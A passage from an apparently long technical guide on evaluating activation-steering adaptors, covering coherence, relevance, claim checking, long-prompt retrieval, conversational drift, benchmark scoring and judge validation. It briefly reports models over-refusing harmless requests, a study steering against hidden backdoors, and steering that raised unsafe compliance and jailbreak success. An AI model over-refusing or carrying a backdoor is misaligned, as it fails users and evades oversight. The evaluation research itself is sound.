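| Incoherent | 43 | 5 |

A and B each give 55 coherent answers that address the question. Among coherent answers, A misses the question in 2 of 57 (4%) and B in 40 of 95 (42%), so only B has a problem with relevance. B is probably also more dangerous in a real product, because readers will recognise A's gibberish at once but may not notice when a coherent answer misses the question.

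The choice of strength matters as much as the mixture of failures. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the top of the range. Bas and Novak describe their averages as covering "all trials" but don't state which strengths those include. If they cover the whole range, an adaptor that did no harm up to strength 11 and destroyed every answer from 12 upwards would also average about 44 for relevance, because it would be harmless at 11 of the 20 strengths.

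The trait expression scores are some evidence against this generous reading. For personality traits, they averaged 90.8 with steering, slightly above the 87.9 for the prompted Llama. An average that high would be hard to reach if it included many strengths at which trait expression had collapsed. If the relevance average comes from the same answers, much of the loss of relevance happened at strengths where steering worked. But the paper doesn't say whether both averages come from the same answers.

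No single strength would have been fair to all 50 behaviours either. A minority, mostly style and format behaviours, improved with stronger steering. Imitations of public figures deteriorated early as strength increased and reached only 51.4 for trait expression, compared with 89.1 for the prompted Llama. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could also be used at higher strengths. An evaluator therefore has to choose a strength for each behaviour and report relevance at that strength.

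Two smaller features of the scoring affect the averages. The relevance rubric penalised hallucination, which was also one of the 50 target behaviours, so it had the same conflict as the coherence rubrics that penalise hallucination. The judge, GPT-4.1, gave a score that was the probability-weighted average of the numbers it might have written. The scoring treated an answer as missing if the judge put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. If damaged answers fall below that threshold more often, leaving them out makes the steered model look better than it was.

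The experiment shows convincingly that relevance falls as strength rises. The figure of 44 is a poor estimate of how much relevance a well-tuned adaptor would lose, and the lack of an unsteered condition makes it even harder to use. Prompting a model to talk like a pirate probably reduces relevance somewhat too.

### Checking each claim against the source

A relevance score of 95 is correct for the summary in which the factory stays open, but it doesn't reveal that the summary contains a false statement. To find such errors, the evaluator splits the answer into claims small enough to be simply right or wrong and compares each one with the source. A claim is supported if the source states or clearly implies it, contradicted if the source rules it out, and absent if the source doesn't settle it.

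Suppose the cheerful adaptor produces this summary of the factory article:

> Easterby's tile factory will close on 30 June, a fresh start for its 240 workers, and the council has promised free retraining courses. The union says it had plenty of warning and will meet managers on Thursday, and local firms are already hiring.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The factory will close on 30 June. | Supported | |
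| The closure affects 240 workers. | Supported | The article reports the loss of 240 jobs. |
| The council has promised retraining courses. | Supported | |
| The courses are free. | Absent | The article doesn't mention a price. |
| The union says it had plenty of warning. | Contradicted | It says that it had none. |
| The union will meet managers on Thursday. | Supported | |
| Local firms are hiring. | Absent | The article doesn't mention other employers. |

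Four of the seven claims are supported (57%), two are absent (29%) and one is contradicted (14%). "A fresh start" is an opinion, so it isn't in the list. With an adaptor for tone, such phrases need to be set aside before judging, or the check will penalise cheerfulness. Rewriting the claims in neutral words also makes it harder for the person or model judging them to guess which answers were steered.

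The unsteered summary should be checked the same way, because it has faults of its own. It also makes seven claims, among them that the factory is closing because its energy costs have doubled. The article says only that the owners report doubled costs. A strict checker would accept the rise in costs but mark the reason for closing as absent, leaving six claims supported and none contradicted. Steering has therefore added one contradiction and one unsupported claim. Without this comparison, all three faults in the steered summary would be attributed to the adaptor.

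These counts don't measure omissions. "Big changes are coming to Easterby!" contradicts nothing in the article, and any adaptor that makes answers vaguer will lower its rate of contradictions. So the evaluator also lists the article's main facts and looks for each in the answer. The article has six: the closing date, the lost jobs, the energy costs, the union's lack of warning, the meeting and the courses. The unsteered summary contains all of them. The steered one clearly contains three. It drops the energy costs, reverses the statement about the warning, and turns the loss of 240 jobs into "a fresh start" for 240 workers. Someone has to decide whether that last phrase counts as mentioning the lost jobs. I don't think it does, and the rule should be written down before the checking begins.

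Across many articles, the share of summaries with at least one contradiction is easier to interpret than the share of claims that are false, because steering often changes the length of answers. One false claim is 14% of a summary with seven claims but 25% of a summary with four. Suppose the site checks 200 articles and finds contradictions in 6 unsteered summaries and 22 steered ones. Two articles have contradictions in both summaries, so 20 have them only with steering and 4 only without. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.7 points, so steering has almost certainly added errors. With the same rates and only 25 articles, the interval would be about ±13 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out chance.

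A claim that isn't in the source is usually a fault in a summary, but it can be fine in other answers. If a reader asks what to do after losing a job, a good answer will contain plenty that the source article doesn't. The evaluator should either check those additional claims against other sources or count only claims that contradict the article.

### Overlooking what the prompt contains

A model can also contradict its prompt by failing to use part of it. One arithmetic problem in *Don't Lose Focus* gives the cost of Ashley's pizza delivery as $15, and the model has to work out what she should pay with a tip of one fifth. When steered towards power-seeking, Llama 3.1 8B replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. On 100 such problems, 11% of the steered answers wrongly stated that information was missing, compared with none of the unsteered ones. Correct answers fell from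 75% to 53%, so these errors account for at most half of the 22-point drop.

This failure is easy to look for. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "not provided" and "insufficient information". This search misses cases where the model overlooks a number and makes up another, which is one more reason to check claims.

The paper attributes these failures to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a vector called a key, and the token that the model is working on has one called a query. The model multiplies the query q by each key k to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information stored with the earlier tokens. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The adaptor in this experiment adds a steering vector r to the query, so a token's score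 changes from

q · k ÷ √d

to

(q · k + α r · k) ÷ √d

where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the weights unchanged. But r · k differs from token to token, so some tokens gain weight at the expense of others.

Suppose that the price in a prompt has a score 12 points above every other token, and that steering cuts its lead to 9. Weights are proportional to e raised to the score, which gives:

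| Other tokens in the prompt | Weight on the price, unsteered | Weight on the price, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 89% |
| 16,000 | 91% | 34% |

The push is the same in both rows, but it does much more harm in the long prompt because many more tokens share the weight.

To measure the shift in a real model, the researchers found the smallest group of tokens that received 80% of a head's attention without steering. In texts of about 250 tokens, this group usually had fewer than 30. They then applied power-seeking steering at strength 4 and checked each head at each step of writing. In 31% of these cases, at least a tenth of the head's total attention had moved away from the group, and in 10% at least a quarter had.

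The remedy, SKOP, removes the parts of the steering vector that most shift attention from the important tokens to the rest, but only in the fifth of heads where the risk is greatest. This lowered the two figures to 10% and 1%. On the arithmetic problems, false statements about missing information fell from 11% to 1%, and correct answers recovered to 70%. The power-seeking score hardly changed, falling from 2.50 to 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the improvement didn't come simply from weaker steering.

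Another experiment gives better evidence that the attention shift causes the damage. The researchers split a truthfulness vector into the part that SKOP keeps and the part that it removes, then applied each part alone to the high-risk heads. The kept part raised the truthfulness score by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy on two reasoning tests by 6.0. The removed part raised truthfulness by only 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4.

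All of this concerns adaptors that change queries. Most adaptors change the residual stream, which alters the queries, the keys, the stored information and the rest of the layer at once. That case is left to future work. Displaced attention is a plausible reason why such an adaptor would make a model miss facts, but how much of the damage it explains is not yet known.

### Retrieval from long prompts

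A needle-in-a-haystack test shows whether a steered model can still use a long prompt, and the evaluator doesn't need to inspect attention. The prompt contains a fact somewhere in a long stretch of irrelevant text and ends with a question about it. *Don't Lose Focus* used such tests from the RULER benchmark while steering Llama 3.1 8B to put its whole answer in quotation marks. That target property was a good choice because quotation marks have nothing to do with finding the fact, so a loss of retrieval can't be part of the intended change.

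The first adaptor in the table changes only the queries, and the second changes the whole input to attention.

| Adaptor | Measure | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fact retrieved | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Query steering | Fact retrieved | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| | Quotation marks | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Attention-input steering | Fact retrieved | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |
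| | Quotation marks | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% |
| SKOP | Fact retrieved | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| | Quotation marks | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |

All three adaptors would have passed a test at 1,000 tokens. At 16,000, attention-input steering failed to retrieve the fact in more than 40% of cases, and even SKOP did almost 10 points worse than the unsteered model. Steering efficacy also fell with the longer prompts, so stronger steering didn't offset the loss in retrieval.

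The experiment covered one model and one formatting instruction, and the size of the losses may differ for other adaptors. Retrieval is also an easy task. A model that can copy one fact out of 16,000 tokens may still fail to combine five facts into a summary, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

The news site can build its own version from real material by putting 20 articles into a prompt, asking when the Easterby factory will close, and checking whether the answer contains "30 June". This needs no judge model. The site should put the factory article at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt in different runs, and run the same test on the unsteered model. Asking about both welcome and unwelcome facts also helps. If the steered model finds the retraining courses but not the number of lost jobs, the adaptor is probably suppressing bad news, and a general weakness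 in retrieval is less likely.

### Drift over a conversation

Steering can affect later turns of a conversation through both the text and the cache, as it can within a single answer. The next prompt includes the model's steered answers, and if the service keeps the cache between turns, the model also reuses results stored under steering.

To separate the effect of the earlier wording from that of the stored activations, an evaluator can turn steering off after several steered turns and generate the next answer twice, once with the stored cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same text without steering. The text is identical, so any consistent difference comes from the stored activations. If the answers are equally bad, the earlier wording is the cause, and clearing the cache won't improve them.

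Xenos and colleagues followed steered conversations for 20 turns, keeping the cache throughout. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, with six opening prompts for each, and then asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that made sense only in the light of earlier turns. Their own adaptor starts from a difference in average activations and filters out directions along which other concepts also vary. A judge model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three:

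| Condition | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Difference in means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| System prompt asking for the concept | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Unsteered | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

Steering with the difference in means kept its effect on the topic for 20 turns, but the model's English broke down into repetitive loops. With prompting, the concept faded while the English stayed perfect. Both problems were already visible in the first few turns as a difference in level, but a single-turn test could not have shown how each would change over the conversation.

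The paper emphasises that its adaptor beats prompting by the end, with 80% of replies passing both tests against 71%. This lead could be due to chance, because there were only 30 conversations for each method and replies within a conversation resemble one another. Even if all 90 replies in the last three turns were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly 12 points either way. The two methods also fail differently. A prompted reply that omits islands is still decent, whereas about one in six of the adaptor's late replies failed the fluency test. Steering with the difference in means fell from 65% to 13%, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The exact speed of the drop may depend on the set-up, because the researchers chose each strength on the first turn and always took the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely.

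They did not score relevance after the first turn, because the follow-up questions depended on earlier turns. The figures therefore don't measure whether later replies still answered the user. If someone asks "Could you give an example of that?" and the model responds with a pleasant paragraph about islands, the reply passes both tests. A judge can score relevance in later turns if it sees the whole conversation, or if the evaluator first rewrites the question to stand alone, as in "Could you give an example of a retraining course?"

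The way the evaluator produces the user's turns also affects the result. Fixed questions keep the conditions comparable, but they may stop making sense once the answers diverge. Herbster and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model play the user, which is closer to real use. But a confused answer then changes the next question, and a helpful simulated user may bring the conversation back to the topic and hide some of the damage. Running a few conversations of each kind is a reasonable compromise.

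To test whether the model keeps to the conversation, the evaluator can plant a fact early and later ask a question that depends on it. For example, a reader mentions in the first turn that she worked at the Easterby factory and doesn't drive, and several turns later she asks which retraining course to take. If the model cheerfully recommends a college she can reach only by car, its answer is fluent and relevant but conflicts with what she said. The evaluator can apply the same verdicts used for articles, with her earlier messages as the source. Asking the question after 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns in separate conversations, with and without steering, shows whether the adaptor makes the model stop using the fact sooner.

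## Measuring task performance

An answer can be fluent, address the question, contradict nothing in the prompt and still be wrong. When the model with the cheerful adaptor gave the total of 240 payments of £2,000 as "A splendid £48,000!", only a reader who did the sum would have noticed the error. Benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, are designed to catch such errors. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. The evaluator runs the benchmark with and without the adaptor, and the difference in scores measures how much ability the model loses through steering. Checking answers against a key rarely needs a judge model, so scoring takes little compute and is repeatable. How much damage a benchmark reveals depends heavily on whether the model has to write anything.

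### One letter or a whole solution

To score multiple-choice exams such as MMLU, evaluators often show the model a question with four lettered options and compare the probabilities it gives to the letters as the next token, without having it write an answer.

Suppose the right answer is B. The unsteered model gives B a probability of 0.80 and the other three letters 0.15 between them. With the cheerful adaptor, B has 0.12, the other letters have 0.08 between them, and most of the remaining 0.80 goes to openings such as "Wonderful". The result depends on the scoring rule:

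| Scoring rule | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Is B the most probable of the four letters? | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of B among the four letters | 84% | 60% |
| Probability of B among all tokens | 80% | 12% |

Steering has no measurable effect under the first rule, which is a common one. But if the same model could write freely, it would start four out of five answers with a word other than an answer letter. That may be harmless, but the letter score doesn't measure the text that follows.

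Errors caused by steering can also accumulate over a written solution. Suppose steering adds a 0.1% chance, at each token, of an error that ruins the answer. Accuracy on a test with one-letter answers would fall by about 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to measure. A 300-token solution would have a 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, chance of containing no such error, so about a quarter of the answers that would have been right would now be wrong. This calculation is pessimistic because real models sometimes correct their errors, but even if they corrected half of them, the loss would be about 14%.

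Some adaptors hardly act in a test that the model answers with a single letter. Contrastive activation addition, as Braun describes it, steers only the tokens after the user's prompt. That may be one position in such a test, compared with hundreds in a written answer. An adaptor that acts only at paragraph breaks in the answer would have no effect on a single-letter answer.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) used steering to try to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model, and they warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage to written answers. Missing this damage is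 a particular problem when testing a repair, because a model too damaged to write sensibly won't carry out its hidden behaviour either and could be mistaken for a repaired one.

Steering can also improve written answers in ways that a test with one-letter answers would probably miss. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, it found that the model often got stuck in loops. Astra built a direction from short synthetic texts with and without repetition and used it to edit the model's weights, which improved the model's mathematics significantly. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) shows that this edit is equivalent to activation steering with a strength that depends on the current activations. Since a one-letter answer can't loop, scores on such answers would have shown neither the looping nor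 most of the improvement.

### The early reports of small losses

The belief that steering leaves general ability intact comes partly from multiple-choice tests. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) took ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, reduced the options to two, and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the correct answer's letter. At steering strengths of 1 and −1, the paper found no significant effect apart from some variation. Braun puts the loss at a couple of percentage points and adds that the same paper found worse open-ended text at large strengths.

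Cutting the options to two makes any loss look smaller. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, and steering reduces what it knows to 30%:

| Format | Unsteered | Steered | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, no options | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Four options | 55% | 47.5% | 7.5 points |
| Two options | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

Under these simple assumptions, a two-point loss on two-option questions means that the language model has forgotten roughly 4% of the answers. That would still be tolerable for many products. But the result covers only gentle steering, one model and one token per question, so it is weak evidence about an adaptor that will write whole articles.

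*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) later repeated the finding with more models. Accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short free answers, usually moved by less than 5 points. The paper's argument that a rise in unsafe behaviour came from the steering itself, rather than from a general loss of ability, depends on this result. The argument is reasonable for most of the models, but one scored only 22.0% on MMLU before any steering. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so that model's stable score is no evidence that it kept its abilities. Another scored 18.0% on TriviaQA, where a 5-point drop would mean losing more than a quarter of its correct answers.

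### Accuracy when the model shows its working

The clearest evidence of large losses comes from *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool on MMLU questions but asked for written reasoning. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When a user types a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without that quality, finds the features that distinguish them, and works out what values those features should take while the model answers.

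The researchers chose 14 such requests, including being concise, empathetic, technical and misleading. They took three questions from each MMLU subject, 171 in all, and told the models to reason step by step before answering. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered each question under every request in four conditions, giving 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini graded the target behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked accuracy against the answer key.

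| Model | Condition | Target behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| | Prompted | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| | Auto Steer and prompt | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Unsteered | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| | Prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| | Auto Steer and prompt | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

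Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one. On the smaller model, adding the prompt to the steering produced more of the target behaviour, better coherence and higher accuracy than steering alone, so there is no reason to use Auto Steer on that model without the prompt.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance. Prompting did not hurt task performance, but it raised the larger model's behaviour score by only 0.02. The experiment can't rule out that a prompt that did make the model funny would also reduce accuracy.

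The averages also combine very different cases. Academic questions already draw professional and analytical answers, so steering towards those qualities could change little. With Auto Steer, the smaller model kept an accuracy of about 61% when steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% for emotional answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones, and the last figure is no better than guessing. With 171 questions, the 95% interval for each figure is about ±7 points, so the large drops are real, but the small losses for the concise and diplomatic requests may be due to chance.

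These results all come from one tool at its default strength. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker setting might have kept more of the accuracy, but they didn't test one. The contrast with the early reports can't be attributed to written reasoning alone, because the adaptor, the models and the strength also differed. To isolate the effect of the format, an evaluator would have to give the same steered model the same questions in both formats.

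### Wrong answers and missing answers

Sprejer and colleagues told the models to mark their final choice with a tag, and counted any answer without a valid tag as wrong. They note that the tag was mostly missing from incoherent answers. This rule is sensible for a product, since a missing answer is of no use to a reader, but it makes the cause of a drop in performance hard to identify.

Suppose 30% of the smaller model's steered answers had no tag, and the other 70% were right as often as the prompted answers. Accuracy would be 0.70 × 66.2%, or 46.3%, which matches the published figure. A model that tagged every answer but reasoned much worse could get the same score. In the first case, a reminder about the format or slightly weaker steering might recover most of the lost accuracy, whereas in the second, the adaptor has damaged the model's reasoning.

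The remedy is to count three outcomes instead of two. Here are invented results for 100 questions in both formats:

| Outcome | Letter, unsteered | Letter, steered | Written, unsteered | Written, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 66 | 65 | 70 | 52 |
| Wrong | 34 | 35 | 29 | 32 |
| No usable answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

Scores fall by 1 point on the letter test and by 18 points on the written test. Of those 18 points, 15 come from answers scored as having no conclusion. The evaluator should read a sample of these answers. Some may have stopped at the length limit, which is likely with adaptors that make answers longer, and some may state the right answer without the tag.

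A score below the guessing rate is another sign of missing answers. Herbster and colleagues found that steering Llama for compassion at high strengths with their fixed adaptor pushed its MMLU accuracy below 25%. Picking a letter at random for each question would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid letters.

### How well coherence predicts accuracy

Because Sprejer and colleagues graded every answer for both coherence and accuracy, they could calculate how closely the two were related. The correlation was 0.302 for the smaller model and 0.307 for the larger one. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for:

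0.302² ≈ 0.091 and 0.307² ≈ 0.094

Coherence therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

Coherence can be a poor guide to whether a single answer is right, even when coherent answers are right much more often than incoherent ones. Suppose half the answers are coherent, and 65% of the coherent answers are right but only 35% of the incoherent ones are. The correlation between coherence and correctness is then 0.30. Someone who predicted that every coherent answer was right and every incoherent one wrong would be correct 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

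The researchers draw a stronger conclusion. They write that steering which makes the output incoherent also destroys the model's ability to do the factual reasoning, and that the link reflects "a fundamental property of how these interventions affect model computations". Two results support them. Accuracy rose steadily with coherence, from 30–35% among the least coherent answers to 70–90% among the most coherent, and Auto Steer had the lowest average coherence and accuracy of any condition on both models.

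But the least coherent answers count against the word "destroys", because they were right more often than guesses would be, even though answers without the tag were marked wrong. The models evidently kept some of their knowledge while writing badly. Marking untagged answers wrong also creates part of the correlation, because incoherent answers tended to lack the tag. Among the most coherent answers, between 10% and 30% were still wrong.

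Despite the 9%, average coherence might still predict an adaptor's average accuracy quite well. Some questions are harder than others in every condition, and coherence can't be expected to explain that. Four conditions on two models are too few to tell how well the averages match, so an evaluator who needs to know accuracy has to measure it. In other studies, Herbster and colleagues saw MMLU scores drop while coherence held up, and Izawa and colleagues saw the reverse. A more coherent model isn't necessarily more accurate, either. With Auto Steer, the larger Llama was less coherent than the unsteered smaller one (3.89 against 4.57) but more accurate (73.4% against 64.1%).

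### Abilities close to the target property

Steering is most likely to disturb abilities related to the target property, and even a hard written benchmark can fail to test these. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity, based on what steering should leave unchanged. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves those related behaviours when the prompts change, for instance when someone is trying to trick the model.

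A review of 12 earlier steering papers and benchmarks found that five checked coherence, three checked performance on benchmarks, and only two checked a related behaviour. None checked whether the results held up under different prompts.

The researchers' own case is over-refusal, where models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering is meant to make the model answer these harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. The researchers used five methods to build steering vectors from 256 training examples, and tested the vectors on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would not simply encode compliance.

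Two of the twenty combinations show how differently adaptors can fail. The linear probe is the weight vector of a classifier that separates activations for good and bad answers. The supervised vector is trained directly to make the desired answers more probable. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions.

| Test | Linear probe on Llama 8B | Supervised vector on Qwen 7B |
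|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered, same kind as in training | 84% → 94% | 84% → 88% |
| Harmless requests answered, a different and harder set | 43% → 75% | 52% → 50% |
| MMLU | 55% → 55% | 62% → 33% |
| GSM8K | 45% → 47% | 19% → 2% |
| Perplexity on ordinary requests | 3.8 → 4.2 | 3.8 → 16.0 |
| Harmful requests with a safe outcome | 97% → 87% | 88% → 93% |

The linear probe did well on its target and passed both ability tests. An evaluator who used only those measures would have approved it, even though it raised the share of harmful requests with an unsafe outcome from 3% to 13%. The supervised vector preserved the related behaviour but did very badly on the other measures.

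There is another reason to doubt the supervised vector's safety score. A classifier decided whether each answer was harmful, and garbled text contains no usable instructions, so some of the rise from 88% to 93% may come from the damage. The researchers chose the steering strengths that gave the largest gap between harmless and harmful requests answered. That rule could not have prevented this problem because it ignores mathematics and fluency.

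Most combinations gave much less extreme results. Apart from the supervised vector on Qwen, no method significantly lowered general ability on any model, and the models mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests. However, adversarial prompts succeeded more often after steering on every model, even where the steered model still refused the same requests stated plainly.

A news site can apply the same division to its cheerful adaptor. The related behaviour that should survive is stating bad news when a reader asks for it, so the model should answer 240 when asked "How many people are losing their jobs?" The site can test whether this holds under different prompts by rephrasing the question to invite a rosy reply, such as "So the workers at the tile factory will be all right, won't they?" If the model answers the first question correctly but agrees with the second, it can still give the number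 of job losses but no longer reliably states bad news when asked.

### Side effects on other behaviours

It isn't always obvious which behaviours are related to the target. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three small models to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. Each time, they also measured other behaviours they weren't steering, using 17 datasets that covered seven areas of behaviour.

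Some of the connections would have been hard to predict. Steering a model to answer harmful requests also made it more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Steering against hallucination changed which political opinions the models agreed with, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Overall, social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed the most. On Llama, the typical change in the worst-affected area was more than 10%.

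Reasoning scores, by contrast, changed by less than 2%. This agrees with the early MMLU reports and probably has some of the same causes. Both reasoning tests, one of expert-level science and one of simpler inference, were multiple choice. The researchers had also screened their steering directions by KL divergence on ordinary instructions, which would tend to exclude the most disruptive ones. Their result makes it unlikely that steering in this range erases a model's knowledge, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could still work through a long problem.

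Evaluators can't test every behaviour. The pattern suggests that after one knowledge exam, they will usually learn more from a small test of how the model treats people and their opinions than from a second exam.

### Choosing the tasks

A reasonable minimum is three tasks: one unrelated to the target property, one close to it, and one that resembles the intended use. For the news site they might be these:

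| Task | Example | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Arithmetic problems with written working | The adaptor disturbs reasoning in general. |
| Close to the target | Deciding whether a story is good or bad news for the people in it | The adaptor has changed the model's judgement along with its tone. |
| Like the intended use | Answering readers' factual questions about grim articles | Readers will get wrong information. |

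All three tasks have definite right answers, so the site can check the model's answers against a key. Evaluators most often omit the second task. If the steered model describes the closure of the tile factory as good news for its workers, the adaptor is doing more than making the wording brighter.

One unrelated task may not be enough when the target property involves suppressing something. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge whether an argument is logically valid without being swayed by whether its content is believable. At the best steering strengths, perplexity stayed close to normal. But as steering suppressed the content, performance on factual knowledge fell sharply, while performance on formal logic often held up better. An evaluator who chose formal logic as the unrelated task could have missed most of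 the harm. It helps to include a task that depends on what the adaptor suppresses.

The unsteered model must also score high enough on a task for a drop to be measurable. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, the Gemma model scored 0 on GSM8K both before and after steering, because it often reached the right answer but ignored the required format. A table that listed only the changes in score would show 0.00 for every method, as if steering had done no harm. When the researchers graded the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered models performed about equally well, so their conclusion held. Very easy tasks can also hide damage, because if the unsteered model answers every question with high confidence, steering can weaken it considerably before it makes a mistake.

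Steering can change a model's answers without changing its score. Suppose that on 500 arithmetic problems, steering turns 40 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 25 ÷ 500, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±2.9. If steering had instead turned 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, the score would match the baseline despite 80 changes. Some of these changes come from ordinary sampling, and evaluators can estimate how many by running the unsteered model a second time. If the two unsteered runs disagree on 30 problems and the steered run disagrees with either of them on 80, steering has altered how the model handles arithmetic, and the evaluator should look at which kinds of problem it now gets wrong.

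## Checking the judge model

Coherence, relevance and most target properties have no answer key, so steering studies usually have a judge model score them. They use a model instead of a person mainly because there are so many answers to score. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three judge models score the same 88,000 answers, which would take a person almost 1,500 hours at a minute each. Judge models can also detect changes of meaning that word counts and embeddings miss, as they did with the planted errors in Pauli and colleagues' rewrites.

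A judge's scores depend on how its instructions are worded. The judge may also give higher scores to text from its own model family, and one quality of an answer may affect the score for another. An evaluator should therefore test the judge on the kind of text the adaptor produces before relying on its scores.

### Asking for one score at a time

If a judge scores cheerfulness and fluency in the same call, a very cheerful answer may get a higher fluency score than it deserves. In human raters, this is called a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion per call for this reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does the same for steered text, with one call for the target concept and another for quality.

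It isn't clear that judge models show more halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human essay raters. In the preplanned analysis, the judges showed more halo than the human baseline. Calibrating judges and people together reversed the result, and no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Separate calls are still a sensible precaution, although they cost more.

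Bad grammar can still affect the relevance score because the judge sees the whole answer. To test for this, the evaluator can take 50 unsteered summaries and damage only their grammar, as in "Factory shut 30 June, 240 job gone". These still summarise the article, so their relevance scores should hardly change. If the average falls from 95 to 80, the judge is marking answers as less relevant because of their grammar, and an adaptor that harms only grammar will also seem to reduce relevance.

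Robertson and colleagues dropped their relevance score because it was highly correlated with coherence and didn't change their ranking of steering settings. But their coherence rubric already covered whether the answer showed an understanding of the question, which probably explains part of the correlation. A study that defines coherence more narrowly needs a separate relevance score.

### Hiding the conditions

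The judge's prompt should include the answer and whatever else is needed to apply the criterion, but not the adaptor's name or steering strength. The people who label answers to check the judge should see the same information, and not the judge's scores.

In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of the paper's authors marked whether they agreed with the labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given to 100 texts. They agreed with 99% of the sentiment labels, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. People who see a score first tend to accept it, so blind labelling might have produced less agreement. Fluency had five levels, which makes exact agreement harder, but it is the most important measure for detecting damage.

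### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose people label 200 answers and find 190 normal and 10 corrupted. Judge A labels every answer normal. Judge B finds most of the corrupted answers but labels some normal ones corrupted.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers flagged, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Normal answers flagged, out of 190 | 0 | 10 |
| Overall agreement with people | 95% | 94% |
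| Recall for corrupted answers | 0% | 80% |
| Precision for corrupted answers | undefined | 44% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.54 |

Judge A is useless despite its higher overall agreement, so a report should give recall and precision for every class. Recall is the share of corrupted answers that the judge flags, and precision is the share of the answers it flags that are actually corrupted.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that would arise by chance:

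κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the judge and the people use each label. Judge B calls 91% of answers normal and people call 95% normal, so by chance they would both choose "normal" 0.91 × 0.95 = 86.5% of the time and both choose "corrupted" 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 87%. Judge B agrees with people 94% of the time, so its kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or 0.54. Judge A's kappa is 0 because its agreement with people is the same as the 95% expected by chance.

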